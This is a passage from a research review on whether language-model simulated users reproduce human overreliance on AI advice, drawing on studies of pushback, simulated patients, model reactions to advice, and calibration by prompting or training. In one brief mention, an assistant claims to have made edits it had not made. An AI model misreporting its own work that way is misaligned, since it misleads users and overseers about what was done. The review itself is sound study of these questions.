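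The conversations weren't typical either. Huang's method picked out unusually clear challenges, and real users pushed back on only 8% to 10% of a random sample of 50 challenges. Ordinary users may let even more pass, though with so small a sample the true rate of pushback could plausibly be anywhere from about 2% to 22%. The challenges and endorsements also came from different searches and differed in topic and date. Within the largest batch from a single search, the stance gap was −8 points instead of −12.

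Some independent evidence supports the finding that real users miss errors. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports a fact-check of 50 real conversations, in which 9 of the 12 responses that made factual claims contained at least one error. Users didn't always notice, and in two cases they preferred the response with the most mistakes. One user, an expert on Italian comics, kept testing the model until it made something up. Another dismissed accurate answers about vaccine safety as propaganda. These few cases suggest that how often people catch errors depends heavily on what they know and already believe.

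A simulator can show both more skepticism and more politeness than real users. Luna's skepticism is therefore compatible with the evidence from customer service that simulators are too polite, and with Liu and colleagues' finding, also based partly on WildChat, that simulated users give much more positive feedback than real ones. Luna acknowledged what the assistant had said in 16% of its replies to challenges and 26% of its replies to endorsements, compared with 2% and 5.5% for real users. Real users often showed neither skepticism nor politeness and just moved on, and 6% to 10% of them changed the subject, which the simulators never did.

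### What silence means

The main comparison leaves out the many real users who didn't reply. Huang included them in a separate sample of 300 conversations, counting no reply as no pushback. Real users pushed back after 14.0% of challenges and 6.7% of endorsements, and Luna after 23.8% and 33.3%. The stance gap in this sample was −17 points, but its 95% confidence interval (−27 to −8) includes the −12 points found in the main comparison, so the gap may not be larger here. Real users were slightly more likely to leave after a challenge, and Luna after an endorsement. Both tendencies would shrink the gap, so they can't explain the larger figure.

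Users who leave or reply without objecting may have accepted the assistant's answer, given up on it or gone to check it elsewhere. WildChat doesn't record what people believed or did afterwards, so we can't infer a high rate of overreliance from a low rate of pushback.

The figures allow a rough upper limit on overreliance. Of every 100 real users who replied to a wrong challenge, 24 pushed back. If none of those 24 later accepted the challenge, between 0 and 76 of the 100 did. The same reasoning gives a range of 0 to 51 for Luna. Because the ranges overlap, Luna's overreliance rate could be lower than people's, the same or higher. To find out which, a researcher would have to ask both Luna and real users for a final decision.

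### Simulated patients

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 adults in the UK medical scenarios to work through as if they were the patient. Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios, which included a sudden severe headache. Participants chose one of five responses, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions that influenced their choice. Some discussed the scenario with GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would at home, usually a search engine or a trusted website.

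The models did much better alone than when people used them. Given the full scenario, they named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right response 56.3% of the time. Participants who used the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right response less than 44.2% of the time. They were no better than the control group at choosing a response and worse at identifying conditions.

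Bean and colleagues then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o as the patient, in 300 conversations with the same three models. They told GPT-4o in the prompt that the patient had no medical knowledge. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right response 57.3% of the time, well above the human results.

The human failures had several causes, which the results at each stage help to separate.

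| Stage | At least one relevant condition named |
|---|---|
| Model alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% |
| Model, during a conversation with a participant | about 69% |
| Participant's final answer | less than 34.5% |

The 26-point drop from the first row to the second comes from poor exchange of information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that 16 began with only part of the necessary information. In 9 of those, the participant never mentioned further symptoms. The models also responded inconsistently. Two people described a severe headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light in very similar words, though only one mentioned that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o advised that person to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

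The larger drop, of at least 34 points, came after the model had mentioned a relevant condition. In at least half of those conversations, the participant left every relevant condition out of the final answer. Some of these omissions may reflect accepting bad advice as well as ignoring good advice. The models suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, and only 34.0% of the suggestions were correct. For example, if a model suggests both meningitis and migraine, and meningitis is the relevant one, a participant who writes down only migraine has rejected correct advice and followed wrong advice.

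Participants did hardly better than if they had picked from the model's suggestions at random. Of the conditions they listed, 38.7% were correct. Neither more nor less trust in the model would have solved this problem. The model failed to mention any relevant condition in only about 31% of conversations, so even if all of those ended in a wrong answer, they would account for less than half of the failures. But the study doesn't report how often people followed wrong advice, so it gives no overreliance rate.

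Some participants did catch mistakes. One person whose symptoms the model had misinterpreted steered the conversation back to a correct conclusion, and another seems to have held back information to test the model's suggestions. Two others apparently treated the model as human-like when explaining their decisions, and one said it "seemed pretty confident".

The simulated patients may have scored better for reasons other than greater skepticism. They may have described the symptoms more fully and so received better advice, or they may have been better at choosing between suggestions. They may also have used GPT-4o's own medical knowledge, despite the prompt. But GPT-4o named a relevant condition in 94.7% of cases when asked directly, and the simulated patients did so in only 60.7%, so they didn't simply answer as GPT-4o would have alone.

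The simulated patients' scores were also poor predictors of which scenarios people would find difficult. Bean and colleagues ran ten simulated conversations for each of the 30 combinations of scenario and model, and in 26 combinations the simulated patients chose the right response either all ten times or never. With GPT-4o, people scored only about 3 points higher on average at choosing a response in scenarios where simulated patients scored 10 points higher. For identifying conditions, the simulated scores had no relationship with the human scores.

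## Why do simulators err in both directions?

Simulated customers are often more cooperative than real ones, yet most of the simulators in Huang's study objected to false claims that real users let pass. At least four things could contribute to these errors. Training may make models too agreeable. Models may know too much to fall for errors that fool people. They may react differently from people when advice comes from an AI. And checking advice takes them no effort. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which models took advice without playing a user, so it shows a simulator's starting tendencies, which its role description may change.

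### Overreaction to disagreement

Developers train chat models partly on people's ratings of their answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. This can make a model sycophantic, meaning too ready to agree with whoever it is talking to. A sycophantic simulator would defer to the assistant it is supposed to test.

*How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change* (Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues, 2025) measured how strongly models react to advice, mainly using Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google. In each of 2,000 questions, the model chose which of two latitudes was correct for a city, and it was right about three-quarters of the time. The researchers measured its confidence by the probability it gave its answer, rescaled to fit its actual accuracy.

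The researchers then told Gemma what another language model had answered and how accurate that model was, from 50% (no better than guessing) to 100%. They had made up this adviser, so they could make it agree, disagree or give no answer. Gemma then answered again. In half the conditions it could see its first answer, and in the other half the researchers had replaced that answer with "xx". People couldn't take part in such an experiment, because they would remember what they had said.

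Across all types of advice, Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its first answer and 32.5% of the time when it couldn't. The table shows what Gemma and three other models did when the adviser disagreed with them.

| Model | Switched, own answer visible | Switched, own answer hidden | Loss of confidence compared with the ideal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 39.2% | 85.0% | 2.6 times |
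| Gemma 3 27B | 39.2% | 73.8% | 3.4 times |
| GPT-4o | 83.8% | 87.9% | 2.4 times |
| o1-preview | 36.2% | 81.8% | not available |

The last column applies to the hidden condition and compares each model with an ideal observer, who combines their own confidence with the adviser's accuracy using Bayes' rule. If the observer has confidence c in an answer and an adviser with accuracy r disagrees, the observer's new confidence is

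c(1 − r) ÷ [c(1 − r) + (1 − c)r]

If an adviser who is right 70% of the time disagrees with someone who is 80% confident, that person's confidence should drop 17 points to 63%, and they should keep their answer. A model that reacts 2.6 times as strongly drops to about 37% and switches. When the adviser agreed with Gemma 3 12B, the model's confidence rose by about 1.1 times the ideal amount, so it overreacted mainly to disagreement.

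Gemma changed a visible answer less often than a hidden one only when the visible answer was presented as its own. When the researchers attributed the visible answer to a different model, Gemma changed it 33.2% of the time, about as often as when they hid it (31.3%). A simulator that answers a question before it sees the advice can see its own answer and may stick to it. A simulator that goes straight to the assistant has no such answer, and one that gets its opinion from the prompt may treat that opinion as someone else's. Adding a first attempt to a test could therefore change a simulator's overreliance rate a lot, even if this had little effect on people.

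Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings may explain the overreaction to disagreement, but they didn't test any models without that training. They also argue that sycophancy alone can't explain their results, because a sycophantic model should overreact to agreement too and shouldn't become stubborn when it sees its own earlier answer. Sycophancy may therefore explain why simulators give in when they have no position of their own, but not why so many of them object more than people do.

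### Knowledge that a role description doesn't remove

A simulator that knows the right answer can reject false advice that an ordinary user would accept, while one that doesn't know has little basis for rejecting it. Kumaran and colleagues' data show that a model's response to advice can depend sharply on its confidence. In hidden-answer trials where the adviser disagreed with Gemma but was only 50% accurate, which made its advice worthless, Gemma still switched more often than not unless it was at least 77% confident. With an adviser that was 70% accurate, the threshold rose to 96%.

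People's resistance to advice seems to depend on confidence much more gradually than Gemma's does. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, the chance that people would give up a correct answer fell only from 82% to 60% as their confidence rose from 50% to 90%. Over the same range, a curve centered on 77% confidence, with the shallowest slope that Kumaran and colleagues found, falls from about 96% to about 18%. A simulator that followed this curve would be more compliant than people when unsure and much less compliant when sure. The comparison is rough because the people heard arguments, while Gemma received only an answer.

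Jones and colleagues found that people are also often sure of things that are false. Gemma's confidence was a fairly good guide to whether it was right, so it would mostly resist advice that was wrong. People resist advice less selectively, because they also defend mistakes they are confident about.

Telling a model that it is playing someone ignorant of a subject doesn't fully keep its own knowledge out of its answers. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, had models play survey respondents and rate obscure products and organizations from 1 to 7. They paired each real item with an invented one that had a similar-looking name. For example, they paired psyllium husk, a food supplement, with "Psyllyer humb". They told the model that the respondent had never heard of the item. A person who had never heard of either item should rate the two about equally.

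The simulated respondents never claimed to know the real item when researchers asked them directly, in 96 questions to each of two models. But their ratings reflected what the models knew. Across five models and 88 items with favorable facts on record, they rated the real item 0.32 points higher than its invented twin (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 0.41). For household chemicals with known hazards, they rated the real one 0.57 points lower. An evaluator therefore can't rely on a simulator's answers to confirm that it lacks some piece of knowledge.

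The leak was fairly small. When the prompt did not explicitly state ignorance, respondents described as experts rated the favorable items 5.51 on average, and those described as having little knowledge rated them 3.89. The role description apparently suppressed much of what the models knew. But a leak too small to matter in a rating could still affect overreliance, since a slight suspicion is enough for a user to ask "are you sure?". The invented names may also have sounded less trustworthy than the real ones, and the study did not compare the models with people.

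*Too Smart for Its Own Good?* (2026), a study of simulated learners, describes a tension between training general-purpose models to give helpful, accurate answers and having them play novices. This suggests that models without that training would have less of a problem, but *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (2026) reports that models trained only to predict text also struggle to "unknow" things. They reproduce many typical human errors, though usually less often than people make them. Much of the problem seems to come from the models' knowledge itself, and training for helpfulness may make it worse.

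The explanation that simulators draw on their own knowledge fits Huang's finding that objections followed the facts. The main evidence against it is that Huang's instruction to use only the user's knowledge hardly changed how often GPT-6 Luna disputed wrong challenges. Lee and colleagues' results weaken this evidence by suggesting that such an instruction may affect the knowledge a model reports more than the knowledge it uses.

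### Who seems to be giving the advice

ChatBench's prompt tells the simulator that it is talking to an AI system, and other simulators can usually infer this. If models discount AI advice more than people do, they will be too skeptical when they simulate users.

*Who Do LLMs Trust?* (Bajaj and Tiganj, 2026) tested the effect of such labels on four models, including Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3.1. Each model answered 300 yes-or-no questions from each of three collections. The prompt included a line such as "I asked 9 domain experts the same question and they all answered NO", with the answer attributed to experts, friends or other language models. The stated answer was right half the time, whatever the label. The table shows how often the models gave the same wrong answer as nine unanimous sources.

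| Type of question | Nine experts | Nine language models | Models' own error rate without advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 36.5% | 16.0% | 10% to 12% |
| Multi-step reasoning | 39.0% | 15.5% | 4% to 11% |
| Moral judgment | 63.9% | 38.7% | 13% to 38% |

Since each question had only two possible answers, a simulator that answered wrongly without advice already matched the wrong advice. On reading comprehension, advice from nine language models therefore added only about 5 points to the error rate, while advice from nine experts added about 25. Advice from friends had about the same effect as advice from language models. In a second experiment, one expert and one language model gave conflicting advice. The simulators seldom changed their original answer, but when they did, they switched to the expert's answer 91% of the time on reading comprehension.

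The models in Bajaj and Tiganj's experiment gave other language models' answers very little weight, while Gemma and GPT-4o overreacted to them in Kumaran and colleagues' experiment. This could be because Bajaj and Tiganj's reading questions came with a passage that the models understood well, whereas Gemma often had to guess a city's latitude. Kumaran and colleagues also told the models how accurate the adviser was. Both results are consistent with models resisting advice only when they have good grounds for their own answer.

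Labels can also have opposite effects depending on how researchers measure trust. The median model that Bo and colleagues tested in mid-2024 was 2.6 times as likely to favor the human expert over the algorithm in trust ratings as in bets. The labels seem to have caused the preference for algorithms in the bets, since the models showed no consistent preference when both predictors were algorithms. In the ratings, calling the algorithm an "LLM agent" widened the gap in favor of humans, and calling it an "expert algorithm" narrowed it.

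The pattern had reversed by January 2026. Bo and colleagues found that all six newer models favored the human less often in their ratings than in their bets, although the difference was not statistically clear for two of them. Correcting the newer models for the 2024 bias would have made them less accurate.

Labels probably contribute to the differences between simulators, but they are unlikely to cause the overall pattern. Simulated customers know they are talking to an automated agent and still cooperate, so a general distrust of AI can't be the main influence on them. People may also trust an AI's advice more than a person's, as Klingbeil and colleagues' participants did. A model that prefers human experts would then be wrong about which advice people trust more, as well as how much more they trust it.

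### Checking costs a simulator nothing

People often skip checks because checking takes time and effort. If a check would reliably reveal an error, it is worth making only when

chance that the advice is wrong × cost of acting on wrong advice > cost of checking

If someone thinks there is a 10% chance that an assistant's answer is wrong, and a mistake would take an hour to fix, checking is worth at most six minutes of their time. If checking takes fifteen minutes, they will reasonably skip it and accept every wrong answer that looks plausible. Fatigue and boredom make checking more of a burden, and a deadline can add to it.

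Checking an answer takes a simulator no real effort, which may be one reason why most models in the trivia game preferred to look answers up. A prompt can describe someone who is tired and in a hurry, but the model still reads the assistant's answer just as thoroughly and can immediately compare it with what it knows. In Beck and colleagues' experiment, people flagged fewer errors when they also had to correct them, and a simulator would have no reason of its own to do the same. Measures that reduce overreliance in people also work partly by requiring effort. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) cites research in which "cognitive forcing", such as making people decide before they see the advice, reduced overreliance but took more effort. A simulator might respond to such a measure for some other reason or not at all, so it would be a poor guide to whether people would tolerate it.

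A direct test would make checking take more effort for both people and simulators and compare how their overreliance changed. The closest available evidence concerns memory. After their simulated fifth-graders scored almost perfectly, Balog and Bakken made the model extract a small number of statements from the text and answer from those alone, which brought its scores closer to the pupils'. Effort may work the same way, in which case a simulator would need an actual limit on its time or look-ups rather than a description of one.

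### Failing to check for other reasons

Effort cannot be the only reason to skip a check, because models also skip checks. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) studied models that review code for security flaws using notes from an automatic analysis tool. Like a person with an AI assistant, these models get advice that is often useful but can be wrong.

The researchers took pairs of functions, one with a known flaw and one with that flaw repaired, and added false notes about them. A false assurance stated that the flawed function contained a safety check that was missing. In one case, it cited a line that only returned an error code. A false alarm stated that the repaired function lacked a check it contained. The model could detect either kind of false note by reading the function. For comparison, the model also reviewed the same functions with true notes about the same operations.

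False assurances lowered deepseek-chat's detection of flawed functions from 75% to 64%. False alarms raised its accuracy on repaired functions from 67% to 79%, apparently because the model looked for the check and found it. In its answers, it disputed at least 80% of the false alarms but only about 28% of the false assurances. In a test of seven other models, false assurances significantly lowered detection for four, by 13 to 19 points. False alarms didn't significantly lower accuracy for any of the eleven model configurations in the study.

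To test whether false assurances are harder to refute than false alarms, Liu and Gao asked deepseek-chat to verify each claim separately. It refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. It could therefore have caught most of the false assurances but didn't check them. Difficulty may still account for part of the gap, because the model refuted all the false assurances about a function in 36 of 57 cases, and all the false alarms in 48 of 57.

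Liu and Gao suggest that an alarm directs the model to a particular place in the code, while an assurance gives it a reason to move on. They compare this to human automation bias, but the model wasn't tired or short of time. Its failure to check must have another cause, perhaps how it divides its reasoning between parts of a task or a trained tendency to accept what it reads. A simulator could therefore overrely as often as people do in one test and still not check more when checking becomes easier, because effort wasn't what stopped it.

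An assistant gives this kind of assurance when it tells a customer "I've processed your exchange." Simulated customers may accept such statements too readily while disputing an assistant's warnings. In the commas example from *MIMESIS*, however, frontier models noticed that the assistant hadn't made the changes it claimed. This is only one case, but it suggests that the bias toward accepting assurances may not extend to every conversation.

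### A hypothesis that fits most of the evidence

These explanations may apply to different situations. A simulator tends to object when it can tell that a claim is false, and to go along with the assistant when it can't. In a chat about black holes, it can check the assistant's statements against its own knowledge. In a customer-service task, it has a goal and some constraints, but only the assistant can look things up in the database, as Zhou and colleagues point out. The simulator learned nothing in training about whether a fictional shop has a particular lamp in stock, so it has little to rely on except its cooperative habits.

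A simulator could err in both directions if it recognizes false claims more often in some settings than in others. Suppose it accepts 10% of the false claims it recognizes as false and 90% of those it doesn't. If it recognizes 80% of the false claims in a factual chat but only 10% in a service task, it will accept 26% of them in the chat and 82% in the service task. If people accept 60% in both, the simulator will underestimate their overreliance in the chat and overestimate it in the service task.

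| | Overreliance in factual chat | Overreliance in customer service |
|---|---|---|
| People | 60% | 60% |
| Simulator | 26% | 82% |
| Stronger simulator, recognizing 95% of false claims in factual chat | 14% | 82% |

In this example, which uses invented numbers, the simulator's rate is 34 points too low in one setting and 22 points too high in the other, although its tendency to defer is the same in both. Real people would also differ between the settings.

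The hypothesis doesn't cover the trivia game, where knowledge couldn't expose a hidden answer. The airline example also counts against it, because GPT-4o gave in and asked for bags on the wrong booking even though its instructions named a different trip. Part of the apparent conflict between the studies could come from measuring different things, since the service studies mostly measured politeness, interest and task success, while Huang measured objections.

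A better test would give one simulator false advice about both real and invented products, as Lee and colleagues' pairs would allow, and use the same measure of overreliance for both. Researchers could give the same advice to people who had heard of none of the products. People should accept both kinds of advice about equally often, but if the hypothesis is right, the simulator will accept more of the advice about invented products. In service tasks, letting the simulated customer see the shop's database should make it object more often, even if its role description stays the same.

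The hypothesis also predicts that stronger models will be less realistic users in factual conversations, because they will recognize more errors. Some evidence supports this. In Balog and Bakken's reading test, GPT-5.4 scored 97.4% and GPT-4o-mini 95.8%, so the stronger model was slightly further from the pupils' 69%. Among Do and colleagues' simulated students, Llama 3.1 8B corrected itself less often than the larger Llama 3.3 70B after feedback on its misconception (73% vs. 91%). But the even smaller Qwen3-4B corrected itself 94% of the time, so size doesn't reliably predict self-correction across model families. In Huang's study, Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 objected far more often than Claude Haiku 4.5, though these models differ in more than knowledge.

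In service tasks, greater knowledge of the world should make little difference. Zhou and colleagues found that more capable models played customers more realistically within the GPT series, but not reliably in other model families. The GPT models might have improved by following the role description more closely, which would help in any task. If so, a newer simulator could be better than an older one at playing a customer but worse at playing someone who believes a false answer.

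## Can prompting or training on human data correct the reliance rate?

If a simulator accepts wrong advice too often or too rarely, an evaluator can reword its prompt or train it on records of what people did. Training has produced the clearer gains so far. The main example is ChatBench, where training made a simulator much better at predicting how often people answer correctly with an assistant's help, which is a different task from predicting how often they accept the assistant's mistakes.

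### Training on real conversations

Chang and colleagues took 396 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral judgment from MMLU, a standard test for language models. People answered them with help from either GPT-4o or the much weaker Llama 3.1 8B, producing 7,336 conversations. When people tried a question alone first, the assistant's help led them to correct 54% of their wrong answers and change 10% of their correct answers to wrong ones.

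Like the pathologists' 7%, this 10% includes questions on which the assistant was right in its denominator, so it isn't an overreliance rate. If the assistant gave wrong advice on a fifth of the questions that people first got right, and people changed right answers to wrong ones only on those questions, they followed the wrong advice half the time.

The ChatBench simulator produces one message at a time and then a final answer letter. To train it for these steps, Chang and colleagues split each real conversation into one example for each message the person sent, given everything before it, and one for the final letter, given the whole conversation. Training makes the person's actual next step more probable, even when that step is a wrong answer, so a simulator could learn to accept bad advice.

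The researchers trained GPT-4o on 8,538 examples from 237 of the questions and kept the other 159 for testing. For each test question, they ran ten simulated conversations with each assistant and compared the share that ended in a correct answer with the share for human users.

| Method of predicting human accuracy | Correlation, GPT-4o as assistant | Average error | Correlation, Llama as assistant | Average error |
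|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant's accuracy when working alone | 0.49 | 20 points | 0.61 | 20 points |
| IQA-EVAL, an earlier prompted simulator | 0.50 | 18 points | 0.43 | 22 points |
| ChatBench simulator before training | 0.41 | 19 points | 0.39 | 23 points |
| ChatBench simulator after training | 0.63 | 15 points | 0.65 | 17 points |

Before training, the simulator greatly overestimated how often people would succeed. Its results also correlated less with human results than the assistant's own accuracy did, and measuring that accuracy requires no simulated user. Training raised the simulator's correlation by 22 to 26 points on a 100-point scale, but with Llama the trained simulator still did only slightly better than the assistant's accuracy (0.65 compared with 0.61). Some of the remaining mismatch is noise, since a question could have as few as five human answers. In a related comparison,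 however, Chang and colleagues estimated that a correlation of about 0.9 was still possible despite such noise.

### Why better accuracy predictions may not mean better reliance

A person using an assistant can reach a wrong answer without overrelying on it. Chang and colleagues examined more than 300 conversations that ended in a wrong answer to a question GPT-4o alone had answered correctly in all 50 attempts. GPT-4o gave the person a wrong answer in only 21% of these conversations, so at most about a fifth of the failures could be overreliance. In 43% it gave no clear answer, and in 36% it gave the correct answer but the person chose another. Often the person had asked a different question from the one they had to answer, or left out a number the assistant needed.

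A simulator could predict many of these failures just by learning to ask vague questions. After training, the simulator's opening messages did share much more wording with people's. Its treatment of wrong advice may also have improved, but the published results don't separate that from the change in its opening messages.

Researchers could answer this question using the conversations and final answers that Chang and colleagues released. They could select the test conversations in which the assistant's last answer was wrong, give them to the simulator, and count how often the simulator and the real person each chose that answer. GPT-4o has already labeled whether the last answer in each conversation was correct, but someone would need to check those labels.

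It is also unclear whether the simulator would work with a new assistant. The test questions were new to it, but its training conversations included both assistants used in the test. Developers usually want a simulator trained on existing assistants that can test the next one. Both assistants date from 2024, and a current model would make far fewer mistakes on these questions. People might also find its remaining mistakes more convincing, and then a simulator trained on the old conversations would underestimate overreliance.

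Collecting new conversations for every assistant would remove much of the reason for using a simulator. *Improving Behavioral Alignment in LLM Social Simulations via Context Formation and Navigation* (2026) notes that human data for simulated experiments are costly, specific to one task and often unavailable. A small pilot study would be cheaper. In *Can Finetuing LLMs on Small Human Samples Increase Heterogeneity*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2025) trained models on a small sample of people from an experiment about disclosing information. The simulated answers became more varied and closer to the human ones, but even the best models failed to reproduce the original study's regression coefficients, which estimate how much each factor matters. A pilot sample may therefore improve level fidelity without giving a developer reliable estimates of a design change's effects.

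### Describing a limit and imposing one

Prompting costs much less than training, but it has tended to fix one measure and leave another wrong. Adding user descriptions to the prompt brought Phi 3.5 closer to human reliance rates in the trivia game but distorted its differences between subjects. Simulated buyers became too resistant when Chen's prompt allowed them to be cold. Huang's instruction to use only the user's knowledge hardly changed how often GPT-6 Luna disputed wrong challenges.

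Balog and Bakken found that taking information away from a model works better than telling it to act as if it knew less. In the main version of their memory limit, the model reads the text once and then answers from at most four extracted statements. They took the limit of four from research on human working memory and did not adjust it to fit the pupils' scores.

With an ordinary role description, Llama 3.3 70B scored 28 percentage points above the real pupils on average. The memory limit reduced this gap to 4 points, close to the 3-point difference between two groups of real pupils. It reduced the gap for GPT-5.4 from 29 points to 13. Telling a model to play a below-average pupil was less reliable and had little effect on one of the two models tested.

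But the limited models still didn't get the same questions wrong as the pupils did. The correlation between Llama's and the pupils' success rates on each question rose only from 0.24 to 0.30, compared with 0.90 between two groups of pupils. Another version, which showed the model the question before it chose two statements from the text, raised the correlation to 0.46 but left Llama's average score 24 points too high.

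As a control, Balog and Bakken took a model's nearly perfect answers and randomly changed correct ones to wrong ones until the average score matched the pupils'. The resulting scores had almost no relationship with how hard each question was for the pupils. An evaluator could similarly correct an overreliance rate by making the simulator accept a random 60% of wrong advice. The average would be right, but the simulator couldn't be used to find out which mistakes people miss.

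The memory limit works because the answers are in a text that the program can remove. It doesn't remove facts that a simulator learned in training, and even in the reading test the models could use general knowledge to rule out unlikely answers. The method therefore seems better suited to tasks such as checking an AI's summary against a long report, where an evaluator could limit how much of the report the simulator rereads. It would help less with a false claim about a subject such as black holes, where the simulator may already know the relevant facts from training.

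A fixed description of what the user knows can also become outdated in longer conversations, because people learn from the assistant. *KnowSim* (2026) compares simulators that learn during the conversation with prompted ones that start from a profile of the user's knowledge but have no mechanism for updating it. To reproduce overreliance, an updating mechanism would have to store false beliefs too. A simulated user who accepts a wrong dosage early in a conversation should still believe it when asking a follow-up question.

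### How far rewording the prompt can go

*AUTOSIM* (Zerhoudi, Mitrovic and Granitzer, 2026) directly compared prompting and training as ways to simulate people who look for information by chatting with a search system. To measure realism, it used a classifier to distinguish simulated messages from real ones. The classifier's AUC is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen simulated message as more likely to be simulated than a randomly chosen real one. An AUC of 1 means the classifier separates the two perfectly, and 0.5 means it does no better than chance.

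The default simulator wrote 37.5 words per message, compared with 12.8 for real users, and the classifier scored 0.88. Zerhoudi and colleagues tried adding a handwritten instruction to be brief, revising the prompt repeatedly with an automatic process, and including examples of real messages. The revised prompt reduced the average length to 11 words, but no prompt brought the classifier's score below about 0.85. Training a small model on real messages lowered the score to 0.45. Three human judges who read whole dialogues could easily pick out the default simulator, but not the trained one.

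The difference also affected how well the search system appeared to work. On the harder of two collections of questions, real users' searches found nothing relevant 86% of the time. In those same cases, the default simulator's searches found something relevant 57% of the time, and the trained simulator's 14%. The instruction to be brief removed only part of this bias, so the default simulator's long messages weren't its only cause. On the easier collection, none of the simulators had a detectable bias.

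This is good evidence that a prompt can correct a visible average, such as message length, without making the simulator fail where people do. But the "real users" were the organizers of a search-evaluation program, who wrote the messages as stand-ins for the public. The study also measured how people search, not whether they believe what they find. A simulator could learn to write like a person from messages alone, but it needs records of people's decisions to learn when they accept false answers. Training doesn't always help either. In Zhou and colleagues' study, the four models built to imitate people scored below the best general-purpose models.

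### Statistical models of reliance

An evaluator who only wants to predict decisions doesn't need to simulate conversations. In *Decoding AI's Nudge*, Li, Lu and Yin (2024) fitted a statistical model to the decisions of 202 people who used six facts, such as age and blood glucose, to judge whether patients had diabetes. Each person judged 30 patients, either alone or with one of three kinds of help from an AI that was right 87% of the time.

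The model first estimates how people weigh the facts without help, using the 53 participants who had none. It then treats the AI's recommendation as a shift in those weights. In simplified form, for people who see the recommendation immediately:

probability of answering "diabetes" = S[(w ± c × δ) · x]

Here x stands for the patient's facts, w for the weight the person gives each one, c for the AI's stated confidence, and δ for how strongly the AI influences that person. The sign is plus if the AI recommends "diabetes" and minus if it doesn't. The logistic function S turns any score into a probability.

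Suppose the AI wrongly recommends "diabetes" and this raises a person's score by 0.9. If the score was −0.5 before the advice, the probability of answering "diabetes" rises from 38% to 60%, and the model predicts that the person will follow the wrong advice. If it was −2, the probability rises only from 12% to 25%, and the model predicts that the person will resist. The formula can therefore represent people who give way more easily when they are less sure, as they did in Jones and colleagues' experiments.

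Li and colleagues estimated δ from half of each person's decisions and predicted the other half. When people saw the recommendation immediately, the model predicted 80.0% of decisions correctly, compared with 76.8% for the best standard machine-learning method. When people answered alone first, the figures were 82.5% and 81.2%. To predict well, the model also needed fewer decisions from each person than logistic regression, one of the standard methods.

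These figures are weak evidence about overreliance. With an AI that is right 87% of the time, the 15 decisions used to test each person include only about two with wrong advice. A model could predict those decisions badly and still score 80% overall. The comparison also didn't include a simple baseline that predicts people always follow the AI, which might do well when the AI is this accurate.

A developer could enter a new assistant's recommendations and confidence into the formula if the task stayed the same. But δ comes from people's reactions to one AI, and they might react differently to another. A new task would need new facts, new weights and more participants. The model also treats each decision separately, so it can't reproduce how people lose trust when feedback exposes an assistant's errors.

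*Utilizing Human Behavior Modeling to Manipulate Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) replaces the formula with a small neural network, which is more flexible. Its inputs are the facts of the case, the AI's prediction and the facts the AI's explanation highlights. Both models need the task as a list of numbers, so they can't be used for most chatbot conversations.

### Predicting decisions from text

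Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, predicted whether people would judge a social-media post to be written by a person or an AI. They collected 21,263 decisions from 2,452 volunteers, who saw each post with AI-written hints such as "Look for em dashes." A language model, Qwen 3.6, converted each post and its hints into a list of numbers, and five small neural networks learned to predict people's answers from these numbers.

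The resulting simulator predicted 71.0% of individual decisions on new posts but only 60.8% without the hints, so it had learned something about how people respond to them. Shu and colleagues calculated a ceiling of 72.9% by always predicting the majority answer for each combination of post and hints. That ceiling is too high because each combination received only about four decisions. Even if everyone had flipped a coin, the majority answer would have matched about 69% of decisions. A score of 71.0% on new posts is therefore surprisingly good, and other researchers should confirm it.

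A separate experiment with 693 people provides stronger evidence. Shu and colleagues used the simulator to train an AI to write more helpful hints. They trained a second AI the same way, but with a simulator that had learned from a language model's decisions instead of people's. People who saw hints from the first AI judged 63.7% of posts correctly, compared with 55.1% for the second, after adjustment for differences between posts and participants. The language model was a poor substitute for people partly because it was too good at the task, judging 76.4% of posts correctly compared with 51.3% for the volunteers.

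The experiment also shows some transfer to a new source of advice. The simulator learned from hints written by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.1, and then improved hints written by Qwen 3.6. The task stayed the same, however. The hints also never stated an answer, so the study gives no overreliance rate.

Some hints for AI-written posts nevertheless drew attention to typically human features, such as typing errors. People judged only 37.3% of these posts correctly, compared with 65.3% when the hints drew attention to typically AI features. Some of this difference may come from the posts themselves, since a post with typing errors looks human even without a hint. The same method could predict overreliance directly if the researchers added a stated verdict to the hints and made some verdicts wrong.

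### Training on human choices in general

A model trained on many kinds of human decisions might not need new data for each task. Binz, Akata and colleagues tested this in *Centaur* (2024) by training Llama 3.1 70B on more than 10 million choices made by about 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. They published the work in 2025 as *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*.

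Centaur predicted new participants' choices better than the original Llama did. It gave the option a person chose a typical probability of 64%, compared with 56% for Llama (both converted from the study's average log-likelihoods). It also beat specialized psychological models in all but one of the experiments where Binz and colleagues compared them.

Centaur also did better than Llama on experiments that differed from its training data. When a familiar task had a new cover story, with magic carpets instead of spaceships, the figures were 60% for Centaur and 53% for Llama. When a gambling task had three options instead of two, they were 66% and 54%. On logical reasoning questions based on the LSAT, a subject the training data left out, they were only 19% and 15%. If those questions had five options, as LSAT questions normally do, giving each option an equal chance would have done slightly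 better than Centaur. So Centaur can beat Llama on a new subject without predicting people well.

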